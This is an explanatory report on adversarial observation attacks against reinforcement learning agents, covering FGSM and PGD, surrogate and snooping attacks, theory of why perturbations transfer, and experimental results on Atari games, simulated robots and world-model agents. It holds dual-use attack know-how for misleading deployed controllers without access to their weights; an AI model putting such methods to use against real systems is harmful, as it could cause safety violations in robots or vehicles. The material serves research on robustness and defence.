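# Black-box and transfer observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents

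## Agents, observations and what an attacker may know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars, and in most of this work a neural network chooses the action. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a change to a neural network's input that a person would not notice can completely change its output. An observation attack exploits this weakness by slightly altering the observations that the agent receives and acts on.

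The most direct way to find a harmful alteration is to compute it from the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Owners tend to keep those weights private, and how much an attacker can do without them depends heavily on what the attacker has instead.

### Pong as the agent receives it

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a simple example. The agent moves one paddle up or down and an opponent moves the other. The agent receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the total reward over a game, called the return, lies between −21 and +21. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. Studies of attacks mostly report the plain sum.

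A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and playing well from then on. If the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner, Q(s, down) is high and Q(s, up) is low. A policy can take the action with the highest Q-value.

The observation is a block of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven Atari games, including Pong. The console draws a colour image of 210×160 pixels 60 times a second. They converted each image to grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84×84 and gave the network the last four images as a stack. The stack shows which way the ball is moving, which a single image does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes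 this as the typical pipeline. The agent acts only on every fourth image, so the stack covers 16 frames of play (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019), or about a quarter of a second. The attacker therefore targets a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

Five training algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to output one Q-value per action and takes the action with the largest.
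- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a second estimate of how good each state is, the critic, with many copies of the agent learning in parallel.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also trains action probabilities directly, and limits how far each update may move them from the previous policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gets a similar restraint more cheaply by removing the incentive for large changes in those probabilities.
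- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, handles actions that are real numbers, such as the torque on a joint, with an actor that outputs the action and a critic that estimates its Q-value.

For an attacker, the agents differ in what their networks output. DQN outputs scores, A3C and TRPO output probabilities (as does PPO on Atari), and DDPG outputs a plain vector of numbers.

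### The perturbed observation and the budget

The agent under attack is the victim. Its weights stay fixed throughout; the attacker corrupts only what it receives. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write this down compactly. At step t the true state is sₜ and the clean observation is oₜ. The attacker adds a perturbation δₜ, and then

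aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ), with |δₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i,

where π is the victim's policy. The next state follows from the true state sₜ and the action aₜ. In Pong the ball stays exactly where it was. Only the victim's picture of it has changed, and the harm comes through the paddle moving the wrong way. A wrong move also changes every later observation, so small errors can accumulate over a game in a way that has no counterpart in labelling single photographs.

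The budget ε limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. Its meaning depends on the units. Atari pixels usually run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image can only store brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a budget of 0.001 is smaller than one step. Fan and colleagues apply ε to raw sensor readings, with budgets of up to 0.20 on some simulated robots and 0.003 to 0.007 on a driving task. Comparing a budget on Pong with one on a robot therefore gives almost no information about which attack is stronger.

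*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first study to attack trained agents in this way, measured perturbation size with three norms and scaled their limits to match. For an input of d numbers, the ℓ2 version limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε√d. The ℓ1 version limits the sum of the absolute changes to εd, and the attacker can concentrate that total on a few pixels. For the Pong stack and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. Against a DQN agent playing Pong, the best ℓ1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one.

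Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use an ℓ2 budget, but their ε bounds the whole length, with no √d factor. Their Pong illustration shows an ℓ2 budget of 2.4 alongside an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Spread evenly over 28,224 pixel values, an ℓ2 length of 2.4 changes each value by about 0.014. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds the ℓ2 length. Below, ε means the ℓ∞ budget unless the text names another norm.

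### Computing a perturbation

The standard recipe is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to see on a linear function of n inputs,

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. Each ηᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε independently of the others, so the attacker maximises the sum by choosing +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives η = ε · sign(w). The output then increases by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if m is the average absolute value of the weights.

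The attack works because its effect on the output grows with the number of coordinates, n, while the change to each coordinate stays tiny. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, a random pattern of +ε and −ε moves the output by roughly εm√n. For the Pong stack, √n is 168, so the aligned perturbation moves a linear output about 168 times as far as typical noise with the same budget. Real networks are not linear, so the ratio is only a guide, but it explains why attackers try so hard to obtain a gradient or a substitute for one.

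For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the weights with the local slope. Let J(x) be a loss that is large when the output is wrong. Near x it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient ∇ₓJ, so the perturbation becomes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

An attack on an image classifier can build the loss J from correct labels, but a policy has none. Huang and colleagues instead assumed that the victim plays well and treated its preferred action â as the correct one. The loss is then J(x) = −log π(â | x), and raising it lowers the probability that the victim takes â.

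DQN needs one more step. It always takes the action with the largest Q-value, and a small nudge to the input almost never changes which one that is, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b),

and differentiated that. Following this gradient pushes down the Q-value of the preferred action relative to the others. The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation; the victim still plays its highest-valued action. In their Pong example from 2017 the result was a missed ball, from an altered input that became identical to the original once stored as an 8-bit image. That agent is old, but the weakness is not confined to its generation: Fan and colleagues (2026) drove simulated robot controllers into safety violations with bounded perturbations computed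 without the weights.

FGSM tries to make the agent choose a different action at the current step, which is only loosely connected to lowering its return. In Pong, most wrong moves don't affect the score while the ball is at the far end of the court. Other attacks use different objectives. Victims with real-valued actions don't output a list of action probabilities to attack, so a common choice is to push the output as far as possible from its original value. Fan and colleagues instead maximise a predicted safety violation one step ahead.

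A single step relies on the loss being nearly linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient ascent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ))),

where α is the step size and Π clips every coordinate back to within ε of the original observation. One step with α = ε gives FGSM again. Fan and colleagues take 25 steps of 0.05ε, each needing a fresh gradient, at every moment of control. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence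 concerns image classifiers and an attacker who holds the right network. When the gradient comes from some other network, a more thorough search finds the worst input for that other network, and whether it is also bad for the victim is a separate matter.

### What the attacker has

Every attack covered here assumes that the attacker can alter the victim's input. Inkawhich and colleagues state this explicitly, as does *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), which studies teams of agents and sets aside the question of how the attacker gained access. This is a large assumption. For example, a Pong perturbation too small to survive 8-bit storage must be added after the image has last been stored in that format, close to the network itself. A black-box attacker lacks knowledge of the network but may still have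 deep access to the system around it. Judging how often attackers have that access outside a laboratory requires evidence from deployed systems.

Attacks also differ in the information used to choose the perturbation. An attack is white-box if the attacker computes it with the victim's own weights and gradients. This report includes white-box attacks only for comparison. Some of them also use the victim's critic, which Fan and colleagues rightly list as a separate requirement, because a deployed controller can run without one. All other attacks are black-box, though the attacker's knowledge of the victim varies widely among them.

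**Architecture.** The attacker may know the layout of the victim's network but not its weights. Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knew the layout, the training algorithm and its settings, lacking only the random starting weights, and another who did not know the algorithm or its settings. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) lists its version of this attack as needing no knowledge of the architecture, but one of the attack's two variants uses the same network structure as the victim.

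**Training environment.** An attacker with the simulator can train a surrogate, its own policy for the same task, and compute perturbations on it in the hope that they transfer, meaning they also mislead the victim. This takes little effort for Pong, since the emulator is public. Inkawhich and colleagues considered it unrealistic in general to assume unlimited use of the environment.

**Query outputs.** An attacker queries the victim by feeding it an input and reading the result. Some attackers can read the scores of all actions, while others see only the chosen action. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. Scores are much more useful because they let an attacker estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one pixel slightly at a time and measuring how the scores shift. A change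 that small usually leaves the chosen action the same, so an attacker who sees only the action usually learns nothing from it.

**Observed actions.** An attacker who only watches the victim can still train a copy of it on recorded pairs of observation and action. Inkawhich and colleagues use the term snooping for eavesdropping on the signals of a running agent without querying it or using its environment.

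An attacker who sees the agent's rewards but not its actions cannot learn the policy from them, but can train a model to predict how well the game is going. This model is a proxy, a stand-in trained on a related task. If the rewards are also hidden, the attacker can train a proxy to predict the next frame.

An attacker may have recorded demonstrations of good behaviour without having access to the victim while it runs. Fan and colleagues used 20 recorded episodes per victim and made no queries, but their attacker also needed a matching training environment.

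Altering observations does not always require reading them. FGSM and PGD, as set out above, need the current observation at every step. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern added to every observation, so the attacker does not need the current observation once the pattern is built. Xiao and colleagues computed theirs from the first frames of a game and reused it on the rest. Andam and colleagues built fixed patterns using only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations.

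| Attack family | Weights | Training environment | Queries | What the attacker reads or records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on the victim | Yes | No | Unlimited | Current observation | Huang and colleagues |
| Separately trained surrogate | No | Yes | None | Current observation | Huang and colleagues |
| Proxy trained by snooping | No | No | None | Observations, with or without rewards | Inkawhich and colleagues |
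| Copy trained on watched actions | No | No | None | Observations and actions | Inkawhich and colleagues |
| Models trained from demonstrations | No | Yes | None | Recorded episodes, current observation | Fan and colleagues |
| Copy trained on query outputs | No | No | Scores of all actions | Observations to query with | Xiao and colleagues |
| Gradient estimated by finite differences | No | No | Scores, many times per frame | Current observation | Xiao and colleagues |
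| Universal perturbation | To build it, unless queries replace them | No | To build it, unless weights replace them | First frames only | Xiao and colleagues |
| Disrupting a team through its observations | No | No | None | Observations of all agents | Andam and colleagues |
| Fixed pattern or random noise | No | No | None | Nothing | Andam and colleagues |

The rows are not ordered by attack strength. In several of the team tasks that Andam and colleagues tested, an attacker who read only observations did at least as much harm as one who had copied the policy from observations and actions. These results differ from the pattern that Andam and colleagues expect and that Huang and colleagues saw in 2017, in which attacks weaken as the attacker knows less.

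## Theory: why a perturbation made on one policy can mislead another

An attacker without the victim's weights usually uses the gradient of another network to decide which way to change each pixel. The harm then depends on how closely that gradient resembles the victim's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives this relationship for classifiers, and it also holds for policies if the loss is −log π(â | x), which Huang et al. used.

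### The first-order argument

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss at the current observation, and let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same observation. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by approximately

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker cannot compute g, so takes the FGSM step on the surrogate, δ = ε · sign(ĝ). The victim's loss rises by ε · (g · sign(ĝ)). With the weights, the attacker would use sign(g) instead and gain the linear maximum, ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Dividing one by the other gives

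share = g · sign(ĝ) / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|),

and ε cancels.

Suppose the victim's gradient is (3, −2, 1, −0.5) and the surrogate's signs are (+, −, −, −), so the third sign is wrong. The four inputs contribute 3 + 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, about 69% of the maximum of 6.5. A wrong sign lowers the total by twice the size of its coordinate, because the attacker misses the gain and also pushes the loss down by the same amount. A surrogate wrong only about the first input would reach 0.5, or about 8% of the maximum, and one wrong only about the last would reach 5.5, or about 85%. All three surrogates have three of the four signs right, so the number of matching signs matters less than whether the signs of the large coordinates match.

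For an ℓ2 budget, Demontis and colleagues show that the share is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it depends on the sizes of the surrogate gradient's coordinates as well as their signs. In the same example, a surrogate gradient of (1, −1, −1, −1) gives an ℓ2 share of about 60%.

A small share can still be dangerous when the input is large. If all the coordinates of the victim's gradient have the same size and the surrogate gets 55% of the signs right, the share is 55% − 45% = 10%. On the Pong stack, a 100% share would move a linear output 168 times as far as random noise does, so a 10% share still moves it about 17 times as far.

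The formula also separates the quality of the surrogate from the weakness of the victim. The size of g limits the attack's effect, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues found that classifiers trained to be smoother had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. They also argue that simpler surrogates tend to be better because their loss changes less when the attacker trains on a different sample of the data.

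Later theory still centres on gradient alignment. *TRS* (2021) proves that transfer must be low when two models are smooth and their loss gradients differ. *DRIFT* (2025) bounds the probability of a successful transfer under an ℓ∞ budget ε by a quantity proportional to both ε and a measure of gradient agreement. Such an upper bound shows that poor alignment prevents transfer, but not that good alignment guarantees it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the gap between an attack's performance on surrogates and on unseen targets by how much the distributions of surrogate and target models differ. An attacker cannot use these results to predict whether an attack will work, because measuring gradient agreement requires the victim's gradient.

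### Where the linear argument fails

The linear term grows with ε, while the error from curvature grows roughly with ε². Alignment at the clean observation is therefore a better guide when the budget is small or the victim's output changes smoothly.

The linear term vanishes when the attacker maximizes the distance from the original action, which is the usual objective against real-valued actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, point out that the gradient of this objective is zero at the clean observation, because the distance is at its minimum there. FGSM therefore has no direction to follow, so they take noisy gradient steps instead. The leading term is then quadratic in δ, so δ and −δ shift the action by about the same amount. A surrogate with every sign reversed would therefore still work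 here, although it would be useless in the linear case.

The derivation also ignores limits on the inputs. For example, a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter. If the first input in the example above is at such a limit, the maximum falls from 6.5 to 3.5 and the surrogate's total falls from 4.5 to 1.5, or from 69% to 43% of the maximum.

Returns reveal much about a surrogate's alignment with the victim only at budgets where the white-box attack has not yet driven the return to its minimum. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN agent on Pong with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, using the agent's weights, and its return fell from +21 to −21, the lowest possible score. At larger budgets, an attack computed on a mediocre surrogate may also reach −21 and so appear as strong as the white-box attack.

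A surrogate may also choose a different action from the victim in the current state. FGSM then pushes the surrogate away from an action the victim would not have taken, and may even make the victim's choice harder to change.

Finally, a copy can match every action the victim took and still have the wrong gradient. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have the same brightness in every recorded frame. If the victim's score for moving down equals the brightness of the first pixel and the copy's score equals that of the second, they agree on every recorded frame. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is zero, so a perturbation computed on the copy changes a pixel that the victim ignores.

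A perturbation made on an exact copy of the victim policy would work equally well on the victim. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that any input perturbation does identical harm to two networks that compute the same function on all inputs, even if their internal representations differ. This follows because equal functions have equal values at x + δ. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the input image worked about as well, or slightly worse, on networks the attack had not seen, while perturbations of the hidden layers mostly failed to transfer. Observation attacks perturb the input, so they belong to the kind that transferred better. But the attacker needs a surrogate that agrees with the victim on *perturbed* observations, which recordings of normal play do not contain.

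### Why separately trained networks might agree

The derivation says how much alignment is worth but not where it comes from. There are three main accounts, and they are partly compatible.

**Similar decision boundaries.** A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network switches from one output to another. In Pong, it includes the frames at which the preferred move flips from up to down. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured these boundaries for classifiers of handwritten digits. In the adversarial direction, an image lay an average of 1.64 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance, and the boundaries of two undefended networks were 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 is easily long enough to cross both. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack.

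The evidence for shared attack directions is weaker for convolutional networks, the kind that usually play Atari games. Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 mutually perpendicular attack directions per image on a fully connected network, of which about 25 transferred to another. With two convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred. They also constructed a variant of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so two models can both be vulnerable without being vulnerable to the same attacks.

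*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the networks' decision boundaries lie. For a single input this is true almost by definition, since a perturbation succeeds exactly when it pushes the input across the victim's boundary. The argument doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have boundaries close together. It also explains little about transfer to a DDPG controller, whose real-valued output has no such boundaries.

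**Shared input features.** *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can disrupt. Networks trained on separate samples learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one network also works on the others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that these patterns lose most of their usefulness under other kinds of training, such as contrastive learning or diffusion models. If the patterns are specific to a training method, attacks should transfer poorly between models with different objectives. Li and colleagues tested the patterns' usefulness, though, which is only indirect evidence about transfer.

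Superposition may explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and pushing on one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes this as an explanation of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on transfer in small networks that differed only in their random seed. When the inputs were independent of one another, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations fixed the whole arrangement. The paper also proves, for these networks, that if one network's features are a rotation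 of another's, the best perturbations are identical.

Those transfer rates come from toy networks. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that the pattern of overlaps recurs across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, though they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Their account suggests that Atari games favour transfer, because the pixels of a frame are strongly correlated and every agent's frames come from the same emulator.

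**Similarly shaped input gradients.** Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesised in 2019 that a proxy only needs to use input features in a similar way to the victim, even if its objective and type of output are different. They argued that an attacker therefore doesn't need to match the victim's decision boundaries. They express this as choosing a proxy whose input gradient is as close as possible, on average over many observations, to the victim's gradient multiplied by an unknown constant c. They do not optimise this directly, since that would require the victim's gradient.

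The first-order argument supports part of this. Multiplying the gradient by a positive number does not change a sign perturbation, so only the gradient's shape matters as long as c is positive. If c is negative, the perturbation makes the victim more confident in its action, at least to first order. This is a gap in the argument for their proxy that predicts the next frame. Its loss uses the proxy's own output plus a small constant as the correct answer, so raising the loss makes the predicted pixels darker. Nothing in that construction links darker predictions to a worse choice of action. The attack still lowered the agents' scores in their experiments, perhaps because disturbing features that both networks use is often enough to change the action.

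Work on defended image models is consistent with the gradient account. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that transfer is stronger when the parts that differ between models have aligned sensitivities, and that shared components do not by themselves make transfer inevitable.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Classifiers for the same task usually learn from the same pool of data, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own, and even its random starting weights affect which states it visits. Huang and colleagues raised the possibility that two agents trained on the same game could therefore rely on different features. For example, one agent might learn to win Pong with a particular angled shot and rarely see the positions that another agent often visits.

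An iterative attack with momentum fits the perturbation more closely to the proxy than plain FGSM does, but in a surprising 2019 result it transferred no better. Inkawhich and colleagues suggested that the perturbations had overfitted to the proxy. Where the attacker had trained a surrogate with the victim's own objective, they attributed the result to the high variance of reinforcement learning data, which they thought gave the two agents differently shaped decision surfaces. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the argument of Demontis and colleagues that models with unstable losses make poor surrogates.

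The other difference is that changing an action is not the same as lowering the return. Zhang and colleagues write the worst case exactly. Let B(s) be the set of observations that the budget allows in state s. Under the most harmful choice of perturbations, the value of a fixed policy π is

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where p gives the probability of each next state and R the reward. Solving this takes knowledge of the environment as well as the weights. FGSM uses neither p nor R.

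Attacks with the same perturbation limit can differ greatly in how much they lower a policy's return. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended PPO controller for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with ε = 0.05 on normalised sensor readings. Its average return was 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 with random noise. The attack that sought the largest change in the action distribution lowered it to 4,469, while an attack guided by a learned estimate of Q-values lowered it to 914. On the Humanoid robot, these two attacks did similar damage, cutting the return from 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036. Both attacks used the victim's weights.

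Relative to a white-box attack, a transfer attack's first-order share of the loss cannot exceed 100%, but its share of the damage to the *return* can, because a white-box attack on the action may be far from the worst case for the return.

### A limit on every attacker

Zhang and colleagues also bound the worst case. Let V(s) be the victim's value in state s without an attack. Then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

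with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|. D_TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the action probabilities move. If a perturbation changes the chances of moving down and up from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.3.

The right-hand side takes the maximum over every allowed perturbation, so the same limit applies to an attacker with the weights, an eavesdropper and someone guessing at random. If the victim's action probabilities barely change anywhere within the budget, no perturbation made on a surrogate will do much harm. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its observations is immune. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random gets the same reward with or without the attack.

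The formal analysis assumes an attacker whose perturbation depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Against a fixed victim with no memory, the attacker faces a Markov decision process whose actions are the allowed perturbations. A fixed rule based on the current state is optimal for discounted return in such a process, so remembering past states should not help the attacker.

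The more serious limitation is that the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Discounted values then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound adds information only if the distance in the worst state is below about 0.01. For DQN the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if an allowed perturbation flips the choice in even one state, including one where the ball is at the far end of the court. The bound doesn't apply directly to DDPG, because its action is a single point and two different points have no overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the distance for small shifts proportional to the shift divided by the noise level.

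*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) works in the same setting and defines the largest shift separately for each state. This suits a game like Pong better, because a few moments decide most points.

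## Experiments with separately trained surrogates

An attacker who trains a separate surrogate usually needs access to the victim's environment, but never the victim's weights. While the victim plays, the attacker uses the surrogate only to compute a perturbation for each observation, then adds it to the victim's input. A complete experiment compares the victim's return under this attack with its return under no attack, under random noise of the same size, and under an attack that uses the victim's weights. Few of the studies below make all three comparisons.

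### Another seed, another algorithm

In 2017 Huang and colleagues tested attacks with separately trained surrogates on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, all using the same architecture of two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three that came within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Each agent they kept served both as a victim and as a surrogate for attacking the others. They averaged each reported return over ten episodes.

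Training a TRPO or A3C surrogate for 200 million steps took only one and a half to two days on a rented machine, and training a DQN surrogate took two days.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) tested FGSM under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms over a range of budgets. When the attacker had the victim's weights, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by at least half in many cases. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Without the weights, the attack did less harm when the surrogate came from another run of the same algorithm, and less still when it was trained with a different algorithm. On most games, though, even a surrogate trained with a different algorithm lowered the return significantly, particularly at larger budgets.

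This order follows from the first-order argument if agents trained in the same way have better-aligned gradients, though the experiment measured only returns. The size of the gaps is harder to judge because Huang and colleagues published the transfer results only as curves of return against ε, without printed figures from which to calculate a share of white-box damage.

The ℓ1 norm was an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, ℓ1 perturbations computed on a surrogate trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much harm as those computed on the victim. One possible reason is that an ℓ1 attack concentrates its whole budget on the few pixels that matter most, and agents that play a game well probably depend on many of the same pixels. Any good Pong agent has to follow the ball, so a fake ball should mislead them all. Another possible explanation is that ℓ1 was also the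 strongest white-box attack at a given ε. If the white-box and transferred attacks both removed nearly all the return, any difference in their strength would be hidden. The two explanations can be separated only by testing budgets at which the white-box ℓ1 attack leaves much of the return intact.

The evidence on training seeds is limited because some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one agent good enough to keep, leaving no second run of the same algorithm to attack from. Because weak agents were excluded, the curves show transfer only between agents that had both learned the game well. An attacker whose surrogate plays badly may do worse, but the experiment did not test this.

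The surrogate trained with a different algorithm still had the same network layout as the victim and received the same preprocessed images. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the algorithm, but it left the effect of architecture untested.

Behzadan and Munir ran an easier version of the test in the same year. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), they trained a second Q-network with a similar architecture on the same experience memory, the store of past play from which a DQN agent learns. Perturbations made using one network also affected the other. But both networks had learned from identical data, which removes the main reason to doubt that transfer would work in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues' result is stronger because their agents each generated their own data.

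### Newer agents

Recent studies mostly confirm that attacks built on surrogates work, though how much less effective they are varies with the task. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks made for one algorithm transfer to others, but that attacks made on A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, need to perturb the victim more often when transferred.

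*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives printed numbers, which the 2017 study lacks. The victims are DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents playing the Atari game Breakout, and each result is an average over ten runs. The black-box attacker has no access to the victim but can play the unattacked game, so it trains a substitute. FGSM cut the DQN agent's return from 356 to 34 when it used the victim's weights, and to 118 when it used the substitute's. The substitute attack therefore did (356 − 118) / (356 − 34), or about 74%, of the white-box damage. The same calculation gives 75% to 77% for the other three victims.

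Those shares are high and very similar, but an agent that still scores 118 is performing much better than one that scores 34. The surrogate's results were also less consistent. For three of the four victims, the standard deviation under FGSM was about twice as large as with the victim's weights. The paper attributes the smaller damage to surrogate gradients that do not match how the victim makes decisions, and to perturbations that overfit the surrogate.

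The three-quarters share measured on one Atari game is a poor predictor of results for a robot or a team sport. The same paper also attacked D4PG, a descendant of DDPG, on simulated robots. FGSM worked fairly well in every environment when the attacker had the agent's weights, but lost much of its effect through a surrogate, especially on the humanoid, the pendulum and the walker. In a simulated football game, FGSM was effective against DQN and PPO agents only when the attacker had their weights.

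World-model agents, a newer kind of victim, learn to predict how their environment will change and then train their policy largely on imagined experience. They compress each image into an internal state that they carry from one step to the next, so a perturbation can affect decisions after it has disappeared from the input. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between four world-model agents from the Dreamer family on a single task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The agents share the same overall design but learn their internal representations differently.

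They generated perturbations on one agent with a momentum-based iterative attack and applied them to the other three at budgets up to 0.16. They measured damage as the average drop in score across the budgets, as a fraction of the task's maximum score of 1,000. Perturbations made on the Dreamer-InfoNCE variant caused damage of about 0.76 to 0.77 in each of the other agents, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for those made on the original Dreamer. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered much more than the choice of victim.

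Transfer also depended on the attacker's objective. Perturbations that targeted the surrogate's value estimate or the spread of its action probabilities transferred best. Those that targeted the gap between the internal state the surrogate predicted and the one it inferred from the image transferred worst. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that value estimates and action probabilities fail in ways that are less tied to a particular model.

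These figures probably overstate what transfer adds. The damage score counts any shortfall from 1,000 as harm, including points the agent would have lost anyway. The budgets are also large for images, if pixel values span 0 to 1. In the paper's main experiments, over ten tasks from the same suite, random noise alone reduced the four agents' clean performance by an average of 18% to 40%, though its effect on the reaching task may be smaller or larger. The transfer experiment also omits cases where the surrogate and victim are the same agent, so it gives no white-box baseline. It supports the claim that perturbations transfer between closely related world models, but it does not test transfer between a world model and an ordinary policy such as a PPO agent.

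### Surrogates from a different environment

All the attackers so far could train in the victim's own environment. A 2020 workshop paper by Pan, Cao and colleagues, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, instead considered an attacker who cannot query the victim and does not know exactly how its environment works. They borrowed domain randomization from robotics, where designers train a system on many varied simulators in the hope that it will also work in a new one.

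Their victims controlled HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated robots that run and walk. The observations were vectors of robot state, not images. The attack had three stages:

1. Train a set of stand-in victims, varying one aspect of the set-up at a time.
2. Train an attack network that reads an observation and outputs a perturbation within the budget. Its training reward is the negative of the stand-in's reward, so it learns to lower the whole return and not just to change the next action.
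3. Apply the finished network to a victim trained under a condition that the attacker never used.

The first stage used 21 versions of the robot that differed in mass, five reward functions, five action-vector sizes, networks with two to four layers, and four training algorithms. The algorithms were PPO, DDPG, SAC (soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for varied actions), and NAF (a form of Q-learning for real-valued actions).

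An attack network trained on varied surrogates generally matched or beat one trained on a single mismatched surrogate when the difference lay in the masses, the number of layers or the action vector. Attacks were harder to transfer between different reward functions, and in some of those tests training on varied surrogates made the attack worse. This is because the walker's reward functions corresponded to different speeds, from standing still to a setting of 10, and a perturbation that topples a fast runner may do little harm to a robot whose task is to stand still.

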